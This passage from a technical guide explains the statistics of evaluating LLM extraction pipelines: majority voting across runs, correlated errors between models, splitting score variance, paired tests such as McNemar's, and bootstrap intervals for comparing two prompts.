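A vote that keeps entries found in at least two of three runs will keep a true entry that appears in 20% of runs only 10.4% of the time, but a wrong entry that appears in 90% of runs 97.2% of the time. The table compares this vote with a looser rule (any of the three runs) and a stricter one (all three).

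| Entry | One run | Any of three | Two of three | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: a customer named only in a footnote | 20% | 48.8% | 10.4% | 0.8% |
| True: Brindle supplies Quill Hotels | 40% | 78.4% | 35.2% | 6.4% |
| Wrong: Velmark's head office is in Rotterdam | 30% | 65.7% | 21.6% | 2.7% |
| Wrong: Ana Ruiz is chief executive of Castor Group | 90% | 99.9% | 97.2% | 72.9% |

A majority vote makes common entries more common and rare entries rarer, whether they are true or false, and more runs strengthen the effect. A three-of-five vote would keep the footnote customer 5.8% of the time and the Castor Group error 99.1% of the time.

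Whether a vote is worthwhile depends on the mix of errors. Suppose the output could contain 900 true entries and 100 wrong ones.

| Kind of entry | Number | Chance in each run | Expected in one run | Expected after a two-of-three vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, stable | 800 | 95% | 760 | 794 |
| True, unstable | 100 | 40% | 40 | 35 |
| Wrong, stable | 40 | 90% | 36 | 39 |
| Wrong, unstable | 60 | 20% | 12 | 6 |

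The vote adds 29 true entries and halves the unstable errors, but it takes three times the processing and lowers the share of wrong entries only from 5.7% to 5.2%. Stable errors rise from 75% to 86% of all errors, so further repeats would expose fewer of those that remain. If all 100 wrong entries were unstable, the same vote would cut that share from 2.4% to 1.2%.

In extraction, the team can do better than a vote by pooling every entry that appears in any of the three runs and checking each one against the reports. In this example, the pool would contain about 878 of the 900 true entries, compared with 829 after the vote. It would also contain about 69 wrong entries instead of 45, so the method depends on a source check that compares whole triples.

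### Intersections and well-known entities

Giordano and Razniewski applied the strictest rule to their knowledge bases about Babylon. They kept only the entities common to all three runs in each group (runs 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9), then compared the three resulting sets with one another. The average share of semantic matches was 75%, compared with 58.3% between single runs.

The three intersections held 689, 564 and 671 entities, or 34–41% of the roughly 1,670 in a typical run. Even after this cut, about a quarter of the entities in one intersection had no close match in another. Giordano and Razniewski did not check accuracy, so their result is evidence only that the output became more stable.

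An intersection also favours well-known entities, which recurred more often in the Babylon runs. The pattern was similar for the DAX 40. Semantic matches rose from 50% for entities that Wikidata lacked to 81% in the second-best-covered quarter, then fell to 78% in the best-covered quarter. If the same pattern holds for the company reports, an intersection will tend to drop small suppliers and keep large ones, even when a report is equally clear about both.

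Popular errors are also stable across runs. The Rosa Parks answer recurs because the famous version of the story has a high probability, so taking the intersection of several runs would keep it.

For the knowledge bases they published, Giordano and Razniewski used a less strict rule and kept every triple that appeared in at least three of ten runs. This gave a knowledge base about as large as one from a single run. If runs were independent, the rule would keep a triple that appears in 20% of runs about 32% of the time, compared with 0.8% for an intersection of three runs. It would also keep a fabricated triple that appears in 30% of runs about 62% of the time.

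### Sending uncertain questions to another model

Low agreement can be more useful as a reason to do further work on an answer than as a reason to delete it. Jourlin (2026) tested this in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs*, using models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The main test used 500 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining at least two facts. Microsoft's Phi-4 answered first, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was the second model.

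| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One answer from Phi-4 | 46.2% |
| Vote over three answers from Phi-4 | 48.2% |
| Vote over five answers from Phi-4 | 49.6% |
| Five answers, with a random 45% of questions sent to the second model | 52.4% |
| Five answers, with low-agreement questions sent to the second model | 55.2% |

A question counted as low-agreement if fewer than four of Phi-4's five answers matched, which happened for 227 questions. Sending random questions to the second model gained 2.8 percentage points over the vote of five. Choosing them by agreement gained another 2.8, so agreement helped identify which questions would benefit from the second model. Two repeats of the agreement-based method gave 54.6% and 55.2%, so the result was stable on these questions.

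Jourlin also reports an "agreement paradox", in which strong consensus is a sign of a shared error. The finding came from 181 hard questions that a smaller model had failed in every version. The table shows how often gpt-oss-20b's majority answer was right.

| Matching answers out of five | Questions | Majority answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five | 84 | 21.4% |
| Two or three | 74 | 31.1% |
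| None | 23 | 4.3% |

The evidence for a paradox is weak. In the first two rows, 18 of 84 and 23 of 74 answers were correct, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in six. Selecting hard questions also removed many of the easy ones, on which answers agree because they are right. On the full set of 500 questions, agreement was a useful sign of correctness.

On the hard questions, majority voting sometimes rejected a correct answer. At least one of gpt-oss-20b's five answers was right for 33.2% of these questions, but the majority answer was right for only 23.2%.

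### What a second model can confirm

Several studies show that models share errors far more often than chance would predict. This makes agreement between two models weaker evidence that a value is correct. Agreement would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. In that case, two models that each gave the same wrong value for 5% of fields would both give it for only 0.25% of fields.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, mostly answering questions with ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate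 models, even when they came from different companies.

Models agree on wrong answers partly because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question would match anyway. On average, the pair's wrong answers matched more often than this estimate.

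Tieman and Markou also looked for signs that two models would fail together. They compared the models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts by compressing them together, since texts with common patterns take less space that way. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared errors averaged 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for those with the least. Similarity of meaning made almost no difference. Because similar patterns predict shared errors only weakly, comparing patterns is a poor substitute for measuring shared errors directly.

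*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects a vote by giving 305 multiple-choice questions to fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, although some agreement was inevitable because each question had only three wrong options.

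| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 84.3% |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% |
| At least one model correct | 98.4% |

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, majority voting beat the average model by almost ten percentage points, and only four models did better, although the paper concludes that voting does not help. A vote among fifteen independent models with the same average accuracy would have reached about 98%, so shared errors removed more than half of the possible gain. Voting is still a poor choice for a team that already knows which model is best.

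All 15 models missed five of the questions. Manrique and colleagues attribute these shared errors to the questions themselves, citing a document missing from the prompt, an ambiguous question, a contested legal doctrine, and correct answers of the "both" or "none" type. Adding another model would not supply the missing document, and a second model given the team's faulty schema may likewise invent the same kind of value as the first.

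Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Those cases include questions that Llama answered correctly, whereas Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also used open-ended questions, which allow many more wrong answers than a list of four options. A second model may therefore catch more false names in a text field than false choices in an enum.

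Tan and colleagues used this difference to find repeated errors. They trained small classifiers to predict mistakes from a model's internal activity, then added the activity of a second model reading the same answer. On a different question set from the one used in training, this addition raised AUROC on repeated errors from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. The method needs labelled examples. It also needs access to a model's internals, so it can't be used with most hosted models.

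Shared errors also make a judge model less reliable. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge accepted wrong answers that matched its own and rejected right answers to questions it had gotten wrong, so it overrated weaker models and underrated stronger ones. A judge that reads the annual report has better evidence than its own answer, but it can still misread a confusing sentence in the same way the extractor did.

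The team can test a possible second model on a few hundred entries that a person has already checked, counting how many of the first model's errors it repeats and how many correct entries it rejects. A model from another company is a sensible first candidate, but these counts are better evidence than a difference in developer.

### Combining recurrence with source support

For each entry from the company reports, the team should record how often it recurs across runs and whether the report states the whole triple. Together, these two facts suggest a cause and a next step.

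| Recurrence | Support in the report | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most runs | States the whole triple | A clear passage | Accept it, and have a person check a sample |
| Most runs | Contains the names but not this relation | A repeated misreading or an ambiguous instruction | Have a person read the passage, then clarify the prompt |
| Most runs | None | A schema that forces a value, or a fact retained from training | Remove the entry and test the schema |
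| Some runs | States the whole triple | An omission in the other runs | Keep it |
| Some runs | Contains the names but not this relation | An unclear passage or an unstable boundary between records | Have a person decide |
| Some runs | None | An invention with nothing to anchor it | Remove it |
| No run | States the whole triple | A stable omission | Have a person read a sample of reports in full |

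A simple vote would delete true entries that appear in only some runs and keep unsupported entries that appear in most.

Human review is most important for entries that contain the right names but the wrong relation, such as the Castor Group error. A judge model can put these entries at the top of the list, but a person should make the final decision. Stable omissions also need human review because no run contains an entry to check. The earlier check of record counts against table rows will find only some of them.

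Some entries need to be checked against a source outside the report. If most runs give a head office that the report doesn't mention, the model may have learned a true fact in training. The team can check it in the company register and, if it is correct, should store the register as the source. An entry that the report does state may be out of date, for instance because the chief executive has since left. The report can show that the model extracted the entry correctly, but not that the entry is still true.

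In elicitation there is no report to check against, so every entry needs an outside source, even one that appears in all ten runs. Agreement can still help decide what to check first. If the aim is to find as many errors as possible per hour, unstable entries are a good place to start. The team should also check a random sample of the stable entries to estimate how many errors recur across runs.

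## Choosing the number of documents and runs

The team still has to decide whether to switch to its second prompt. Before comparing the two scores, it should work out the smallest lead its test could detect. That depends on how many reports have reference lists, how many times the team runs each prompt on them, and how much data noise and prediction noise the scores contain.

### Splitting the variance

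Suppose the team scores one field, the list of customers. Each run on a report scores 1 if the extracted list is complete and has no false names, and 0 otherwise. The table shows the average scores for four hypothetical reports over a very large number of runs.

| | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| New prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.65 |
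| New minus old | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The old prompt's data variance is the variance of its four averages, 0.155. Its prediction variance is the variance between runs on the same report, averaged over the reports. For a score of 0 or 1 with average p, the variance between runs is p × (1 − p). This gives 0, 0.09, 0.25 and 0, or 0.085 on average. The two parts add up to 0.24, the variance of a single run on a randomly chosen report:

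total variance = data variance + prediction variance

For a mean score over N reports with K runs each:

variance of the mean score = (data variance + prediction variance ÷ K) ÷ N

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. Adding reports reduces both parts of the variance, while adding runs reduces only the prediction part.

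### Claims about these reports and about reports in general

If the team only wants to know which prompt does better on the 200 reports it already has, it can leave the data variance out of the formula. To make a claim about next year's reports or other companies, it has to include that variance, because the other prompt might have done better on a different 200 reports. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the fixed set and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy on the wider population. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

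The general claim also assumes that the 200 reports resemble a random sample of the reports the pipeline will process later, including those of small companies.

The sample size N is the number of reports, even if the team scores each entry separately. Entries from one report share its layout and wording, so they tend to be right or wrong together. With m entries per report and a correlation of ρ between their scores, treating the entries as independent understates the variance of the mean score by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 25 entries per report and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 3.4, so 5,000 entries carry about as much information as 1,500 independent ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a larger effect in a reading test with many questions per passage. The correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, which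 makes the variance nine times as large.

### Scoring both prompts on the same reports

Both prompts always succeed on Report 1 and always fail on Report 4. If the team tested each prompt on a different sample, one prompt could win by drawing easier reports. Testing both on the same reports and subtracting the scores report by report cancels this shared difficulty. The method is called pairing:

paired data variance = data variance of A + data variance of B − 2 × covariance of their average scores

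The data variances of the two prompts in the table add up to 0.32, but the variance of the differences in the last row is only 0.0025. The prediction variances, 0.085 and 0.060, still add up to 0.145 because chance affects each run separately.

Pairing takes no extra runs or labels. The team only has to save the score of each report as well as the overall average.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured how much pairing helps in practice by comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests of mathematics, programming and other subjects, using millions of scored answers. Where a test had several answers per question from each model, Wang also separated paired data noise from paired prediction noise.

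Prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On the maths test MATH500, with about 1,000 answers per question, the data part of the standard error was typically less than half the prediction part. Wang suggests that the same questions are hard for models trained on similar data with similar methods, so pairing their results by question removes most of the data noise.

The figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, show the combined effect of pairing and averaging over many runs. They are for typical pairs of models with an accuracy of about 50%.

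| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Different questions, many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Same questions, many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Either method alone lowers the threshold only from 11 points to 8, because the other source of noise remains. Using both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points.

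Wang's data all come from tests that mark answers right or wrong, so the pattern may differ for scores such as F1. The pattern also depended on temperature. On the programming test CRUXEval, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same.

An example from Miller helps explain why a lower temperature doesn't reduce the total variance. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At temperature 1, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. At temperature 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every other chance becomes 0. The prediction variance disappears, but the data variance rises to 1/4, which equals the total at temperature 1. Extra runs could bring the total down towards 1/12 at temperature 1,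 but they don't reduce it at temperature 0. Miller therefore advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise.

### The calculation for 200 reports

Suppose each prompt gets about 72% of the customer lists right, with a data variance of 0.11 and a prediction variance of 0.09. The prompts mostly struggle with the same reports, so pairing cuts the combined data variance from 0.22 to 0.02. The combined prediction variance is 0.18. With one run of each prompt:

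standard error = √((0.02 + 0.18) ÷ 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points

A measured lead must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the usual 5% level, which makes the detectable difference 6.2 points. The table gives this figure for several designs. Its last column gives the true lead that the test would detect 80% of the time, about 2.80 standard errors.

| Reports and runs | Detectable difference, these reports only | Detectable difference, reports in general | True lead detected 80% of the time, reports in general |
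|---|---|---|---|
| 200 reports, 1 run | 5.9 points | 6.2 points | 8.9 points |
| 200 reports, 5 runs | 2.6 points | 3.3 points | 4.7 points |
| 200 reports, unlimited runs | 0 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 800 reports, 1 run | 2.9 points | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |

Five runs on 200 reports are nearly as good as one run on 800. Without pairing, the smallest detectable difference on 200 reports would be 6.5 points, even with unlimited runs.

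The last column matters most when planning a test. If the new prompt's true lead is exactly 6.2 points, the measured lead will fall below 6.2 about half the time, and the team will miss a real improvement. Miller's sample-size formula builds in the 80% chance:

N = 2.80² × (paired data variance + paired prediction variance ÷ K) ÷ (lead to detect)²

To detect a true lead of 3 points, the team would need about 1,740 reports with one run, 490 with five runs or 175 with unlimited runs. A lead of 1 point would take nine times as many reports in each case, so 200 reports are too few however many times the team runs the prompts.

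In an example, Miller calculates that 969 questions are needed to detect a difference of 3 points, but mistakenly uses a paired data variance of 1/9. The stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 727.

A team that hasn't yet measured any variances can use a rule of thumb from Wang. With pairing and one run, the standard error of the difference is close to √(p(1 − p) ÷ N), where p is the accuracy. For 72% accuracy and 200 reports, this also gives 3.2 points. The rule applies only to right-or-wrong scores. An F1 score for each report usually varies less, because it averages over many entries, so the team should measure its variances separately.

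### Labelling costs and computing costs

More runs use computing time, while more reports also use the time of a person who writes reference lists. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the number of runs that makes the best use of a fixed budget:

best K = √((prediction variance × cost of adding a document) ÷ (data variance × cost of a run))

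For the two prompts, the best K is 3 × √(labelling cost ÷ run cost), where a run means one run of each prompt. If a reference list costs $10 and a run on one report costs $0.40, the best K is 15. The table shows the team's options with a budget of $2,080.

| Runs per report | Cost per report | Reports | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.40 | 200 | 6.2 points |
| 5 | $12.00 | 173 | 3.5 points |
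| 15 | $16.00 | 130 | 3.1 points |
| 30 | $22.00 | 94 | 3.3 points |

Labelling 800 reports and running each prompt once would also give 3.1 points, but would cost $8,320. The exact number of runs matters little after the first few. If a person has to score every output by hand, each run costs far more, so the best number of runs is lower.

If every run of both prompts returns the same list for a report, the difference between the prompts is 0 whether that list is right or wrong, so the team can skip the reference list for that report. It must still count the report in N, because leaving it out would exaggerate one prompt's lead over the other. The team would need the reference list to measure either prompt's own accuracy.

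Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring What Matters*, automated this saving for comparisons between a model and its updated versions. After duplicates had been removed, their program avoided 55.8% of the remaining scoring for one small model and 90.1% for another. These tests used a sampling method that makes identical outputs more common, so ordinary runs would probably save less.

### How much repetition can buy

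Zhou and colleagues measured the benefit of repeated runs on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They ran 16 models five times on each problem with each of two prompts, and the site's own tests judged every program. From the results they calculated a ceiling, the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance of a score:

ceiling = 1 + prediction variance ÷ data variance

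The median ceiling was 1.34, with a range of 1.05 to 1.71 across models. Since the width of a confidence interval depends on the square root of the variance, unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. The gain is small because about 80% of the problems had the same verdict in all five runs, so repeating them added almost no information.

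*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar result on the multiple-choice test MMLU. For the same number of requests, asking each question three times gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using more questions first and then more prompt wordings.

These results only seem to contradict Wang's, because they concern the score of a single model, where the full data variance remains. For one of the team's prompts alone, the ceiling is 1 + 0.09 ÷ 0.11 = 1.8. For the paired difference between the prompts, it is 1 + 0.18 ÷ 0.02 = 10, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval by 68%. Repetition therefore helps much more when comparing two similar pipelines than when measuring one.

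The figures for code may not apply to extraction for two other reasons. Zhou and colleagues used a temperature of 0.3 for most models, and a higher temperature would probably increase the prediction variance. A program also either passes all its tests or fails, while a list of customers can gain or lose one name in each run. In the Italian tax pipeline of Piccioli and colleagues, for example, two runs agreed on the legal issues with an F1 of only 78.3%. Two different lists can still get the same score, however, if both are wrong.

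Prediction noise also differs greatly between extraction pipelines:

- **Personal details in clinical text.** *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports five trials each of several methods for finding these details. The standard deviation of F1 was 0.002 for a single pass with one Claude model. It was 0.018 for a pipeline with another Claude model, in which an auditing step could reverse earlier deletions.
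- **Tables built from text.** In *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025), most standard deviations of F1 over five runs were below 3 points. One model reached 7.6 points on academic texts because some of its files had formatting errors.
- **Pathology reports.** *Digital Registrar* describes 30 runs of a pipeline built on gpt-oss-20b. The rate at which a report's classification flipped between runs was 3.6% for eligibility and 1.8% for the organ.

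These figures cover only prediction noise. To find its own ceiling, the team also needs the data variance.

### Estimating the variances from a pilot

A pilot with 50 labelled reports and five runs of each prompt would give usable estimates.

1. For each report and prompt, calculate the variance of the five scores, dividing by 4 instead of 5. Average over the reports, then add the results for the two prompts. This is the paired prediction variance.
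2. For each report, subtract the old prompt's average score from the new prompt's. Calculate the variance of these differences across the reports.
3. Subtract one fifth of the prediction variance from the result of step 2. This is the paired data variance.

The third step is easy to forget, but an average of five runs still contains prediction noise. Skipping it in the running example would give an estimate of about 0.056 instead of 0.02. When Wang left out this correction on MATH500, the typical error in the data variance was about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. If the corrected estimate is negative, the true value is probably small, and the team should label more reports before relying on the estimate.

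Wang shows that estimating prediction noise from the spread of the five overall scores discards most of the information. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times as large as that of an estimate based on the scores of individual questions.

Two or three runs can be enough for a rough estimate. Zhou and colleagues used that many runs on half of their problems to predict the ceiling on the other half, with an average error of 0.18 to 0.27. That error is large for a median ceiling of 1.34, but it would hardly matter for a ceiling near 10.

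### Sharing random numbers

Pairing doesn't cancel prediction noise, because each prompt normally gets its own random numbers. Suppose "Leeds" is the right answer for one report, with a probability of 0.70 under the old prompt and 0.72 under the new one, and the software picks it whenever a random number falls below that probability. With separate random numbers, exactly one prompt is right in 41% of runs. If both prompts use the same number, exactly one is right only when that number falls between 0.70 and 0.72, which happens in 2% of runs. Sharing the number leaves the average difference at 2 percentage points but reduces the prediction variance of the difference from 0.41 to 0.02.

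*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to whole answers by giving two models the same random numbers at every token. Comparing Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions took 40% fewer samples for the same accuracy. The saving reached 75% for very similar models, such as a model and its compressed version. The method saved almost no samples for very different models, because the same random numbers led them to unrelated answers.

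The method requires control of the sampler, so it suits open-weight models on the team's own server better than hosted ones. In its basic form, it also requires both models to split text into the same tokens, which is always the case when comparing two prompts on one model. The benefit will probably shrink in long lists, because one extra name in one output shifts every later token to a different random number.

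Each report should have its own seed in each run, and only the two prompts should share it. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026), when all the questions in a run shared a seed, the answers of Qwen2.5-7B moved towards the same letters, and the mix of letters varied about 12 times as much between runs as chance would predict. The number of correct answers did not become more variable in that test, but the formulas above assume that chance affects each document separately.

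Shared random numbers can change another common statistic, the share of reports on which each prompt wins. In the Leeds example, the old prompt wins 19.6% of runs and the new one 21.6% with separate numbers, but 0% and 2% with shared ones. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show that sharing random numbers can even change the ranking by average win rate when more than two models are compared. The team should therefore compare average scores instead of win rates.

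### Errors that more documents cannot remove

Extra reports and runs don't correct bias in the scoring. In a safety test that Messing analysed, three judge models rated the answers, and differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Adding test items would not have reduced that variance.

In a paired comparison, a judge that favours one prompt's style does more harm than one that is equally strict with both, because equal strictness mostly cancels out. If the new prompt produces "Halden Stores plc" and the judge accepts only "Halden Stores", the new prompt loses points on every such report, and a larger sample only makes the false result look more certain. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) concludes that only more judges can reduce this kind of variance. For the customer lists, the team can avoid much of this problem by standardising company names with fixed rules before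 scoring.

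## Testing a small difference between two systems

Suppose the team runs both prompts once on its 200 labelled reports, and the new prompt gets six more customer lists right, a lead of 3 percentage points. To judge that lead, the team first needs to know how much the score varies between runs when nothing changes.

### Comparing a system with itself

The team can run the old prompt twice and score the two runs as if they came from different prompts. With the prediction variance assumed above (0.09), the verdict would change between runs on about 36 of the 200 reports (2 × 0.09 × 200). Most of these changes would cancel out, but the two scores would still typically differ by about 3 points, which is as large as the new prompt's lead.

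Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran this check on Llama 3.1 8B with 25,282 test questions. When they repeated the same command, 163 answers went from right to wrong and 168 from wrong to right, so accuracy changed by only 0.02 percentage points. All but three of these changes were in one set of 5,000 maths problems, affecting 6.6% of them, and four of the other five sets had no changes.

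Running the same model on different hardware or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8% of the verdicts. Overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 points, but on one set of 756 questions it rose by 0.53 points.

### McNemar's test

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results in 1947. It starts by sorting the reports into four groups:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
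|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt right** | 135 | 9 |
| **Old prompt wrong** | 15 | 41 |

The 135 reports that both prompts get right and the 41 that both get wrong give no information about which prompt is better. Only the 24 disagreements do. If the prompts were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the disagreements did:

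two-sided p = 2 × probability of at least c heads in b + c tosses

Here c is the larger count and b the smaller. Six disagreements that all favour the new prompt give a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. The table shows four ways the same 3-point lead could arise.

| Old prompt alone right | New prompt alone right | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 23 | 0.43 |
| 9 | 15 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.07 |
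| 0 | 6 | 0.03 |

Only the last result is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The first row is closest to what the team should expect, since the variances assumed above imply about 40 disagreements. The last two rows would require a pipeline that varies much less. With five or fewer disagreements, the two-sided p can't fall below 0.05, even if they all favor the same system.

A large lead on few documents can be weaker evidence than a small lead on many. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with 20 items, in which a new method fixes eight errors and introduces one. The gain is 35 points, but the p-value is 0.04, slightly higher than the p-value for the 3-point lead in the last row.

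McNemar's original formula, (b − c)² ÷ (b + c), is an approximation that can mislead when the counts are small. For a split of 1 to 7, it gives a p of 0.03, while the exact version gives 0.07. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) sensibly uses the exact version whenever there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

The test works only if each result includes its document's identifier. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) had results for 5,000 items in each condition but did not link them across conditions, so it could compare only three run averages per condition, which is far weaker evidence.

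### Detecting a drop of 0.3 points

Kübler and colleagues wanted to know whether compressing a model makes it worse, so they used a one-sided test, which counts only splits in which the compressed model does worse. This halves the p-value when the observed result is a loss.

| Version of the model | Answers lost | Answers gained | Drop in accuracy (points) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain repeat | 163 | 168 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
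| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit weights | 1,095 | 1,106 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8-bit cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | 0.79 | 0.00002 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 8-bit cache | 453 | 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 |

The second version changed about 2,200 verdicts and the third about 2,300, but only the third lost accuracy. The number of changed verdicts alone is therefore a poor sign that a system has become worse.

The evidence for the 0.29-point drop is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. A two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.05. The researchers combined the results from different question sets in three ways and flagged a model if any of the three p-values was below 0.05. For this model, the p-values were 0.025, 0.046 and 0.076. The model was also one of 13 altered versions, so one false alarm would not be surprising. The 0.79-point drop doesn't have this problem.

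Detecting even this borderline drop took 20,282 questions. On 200 reports, 0.3 points is less than one report.

A team may use a one-sided test if it decides beforehand that only one direction matters. For the split of 1 to 7, the one-sided p is 0.035, so a team that chose its test after seeing the result could turn a non-significant lead into a significant one.

### Counting reruns as new documents

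Suppose the team gets a split of 9 to 15 and runs both prompts four more times to strengthen the evidence. In the extreme case, every rerun returns the same output. Adding up the five runs gives 45 to 75, and McNemar's test gives a p of about 0.008 instead of 0.31. The team has no new evidence of a difference between the prompts, because it has counted the same 24 disagreements five times. Kübler and colleagues warn that adding up enough reruns can make p as small as one likes.

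Reruns that do differ carry some information, but adding them up still overstates it, since five results for one report are not results for five reports. The correct method first averages the runs for each report:

1. For each report, calculate the share of the new prompt's runs that were right and subtract the old prompt's share.
2. Average these differences over the 200 reports.
3. Reverse the sign of each report's difference with a probability of one half, and average again. Repeat this, say, 10,000 times.
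4. Count how often the random average is at least as far from zero as the real one. Add 1 to that count and divide by 10,001 to get p.

This is a permutation test. If the prompts are equally good, swapping their results on any report should make no systematic difference. Five identical reruns give the same differences as one run, so p stays at about 0.31.

The method also works for scores that are not just right or wrong, such as an F1 for each report. Kübler and colleagues used it on a test that scores the overlap between a model's answer and reference answers. For one compressed model, p was 0.00001 with the full scores but 0.04 after they converted each score to pass or fail.

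Another valid approach is to reduce the runs to one verdict per document. *DRBENCHER* (2026) takes the majority of three runs on each of 268 questions and applies McNemar's test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4% (p = 0.24). A majority verdict treats two successes out of three the same as three out of three, so it discards some of the information from the reruns. It also measures the accuracy of a vote, which is the wrong measure for a pipeline that will run once per report.

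### An interval for a difference in F1

The team may prefer to calculate a single F1 across all 5,000 entries instead of judging each report separately. The bootstrap can then show how much the difference in F1 between the two prompts depends on which reports were in the sample. Suppose there are only three reports and each prompt returns as many entries as the reference list contains.

| Report | Entries in the reference | Old prompt, right | New prompt, right |
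|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| B | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| C | 30 | 24 | 23 |

The old prompt gets 44 of 60 entries right, for an F1 of 0.733, and the new one gets 46, for an F1 of 0.767, a difference of 3.3 points. The program now draws three reports at random from the table, allowing repeats. If it draws A, A and B, the new prompt leads by 10 points. If it draws B, C and C, the two tie. If it draws C three times, the old prompt leads by 3.3 points.

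With 200 reports, the program draws 200 each time and always keeps the two prompts' results for a report together. If there are several runs, all the runs of a report should stay together too. After repeating this 10,000 times, the program sorts the differences and discards the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval. If it contains zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

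Entries from one report are not independent, so resampling single entries instead of whole reports would make the interval too narrow. Piccioli and colleagues therefore resampled whole judgments when they validated their Italian tax pipeline. Their intervals show that a few dozen documents can support few firm conclusions.

| Legal issues compared with | Judgments | F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
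| First expert | 20 | 72.7% | 56.4–91.2% |
| Second expert | 20 | 83.6% | 67.5–100% |
| First expert | 35 | 80.3% | 67.6–92.2% |
| Second expert | 35 | 87.9% | 77.1–97.1% |

The first interval is 35 points wide. The width shrinks with the square root of the number of documents, so 200 similar judgments would give an interval of about 11 points, which is still far too wide to determine a score to within 3 points.

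When two systems are scored on the same documents, the interval for the difference between their scores is usually narrower than their separate intervals suggest, so an overlap between those intervals doesn't show that the difference is noise. Kübler and colleagues calculate that if both models get about half of the questions right and disagree on 10% of them, treating the scores as independent makes the uncertainty in the difference about 2.2 times too large.

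Bootstrap intervals reflect only the kinds of documents in the sample. If none of the 200 reports is a scanned document, the intervals won't reflect how the prompts handle scans. The intervals also become unreliable when the sample has very few documents.

### Choosing the best of many prompts

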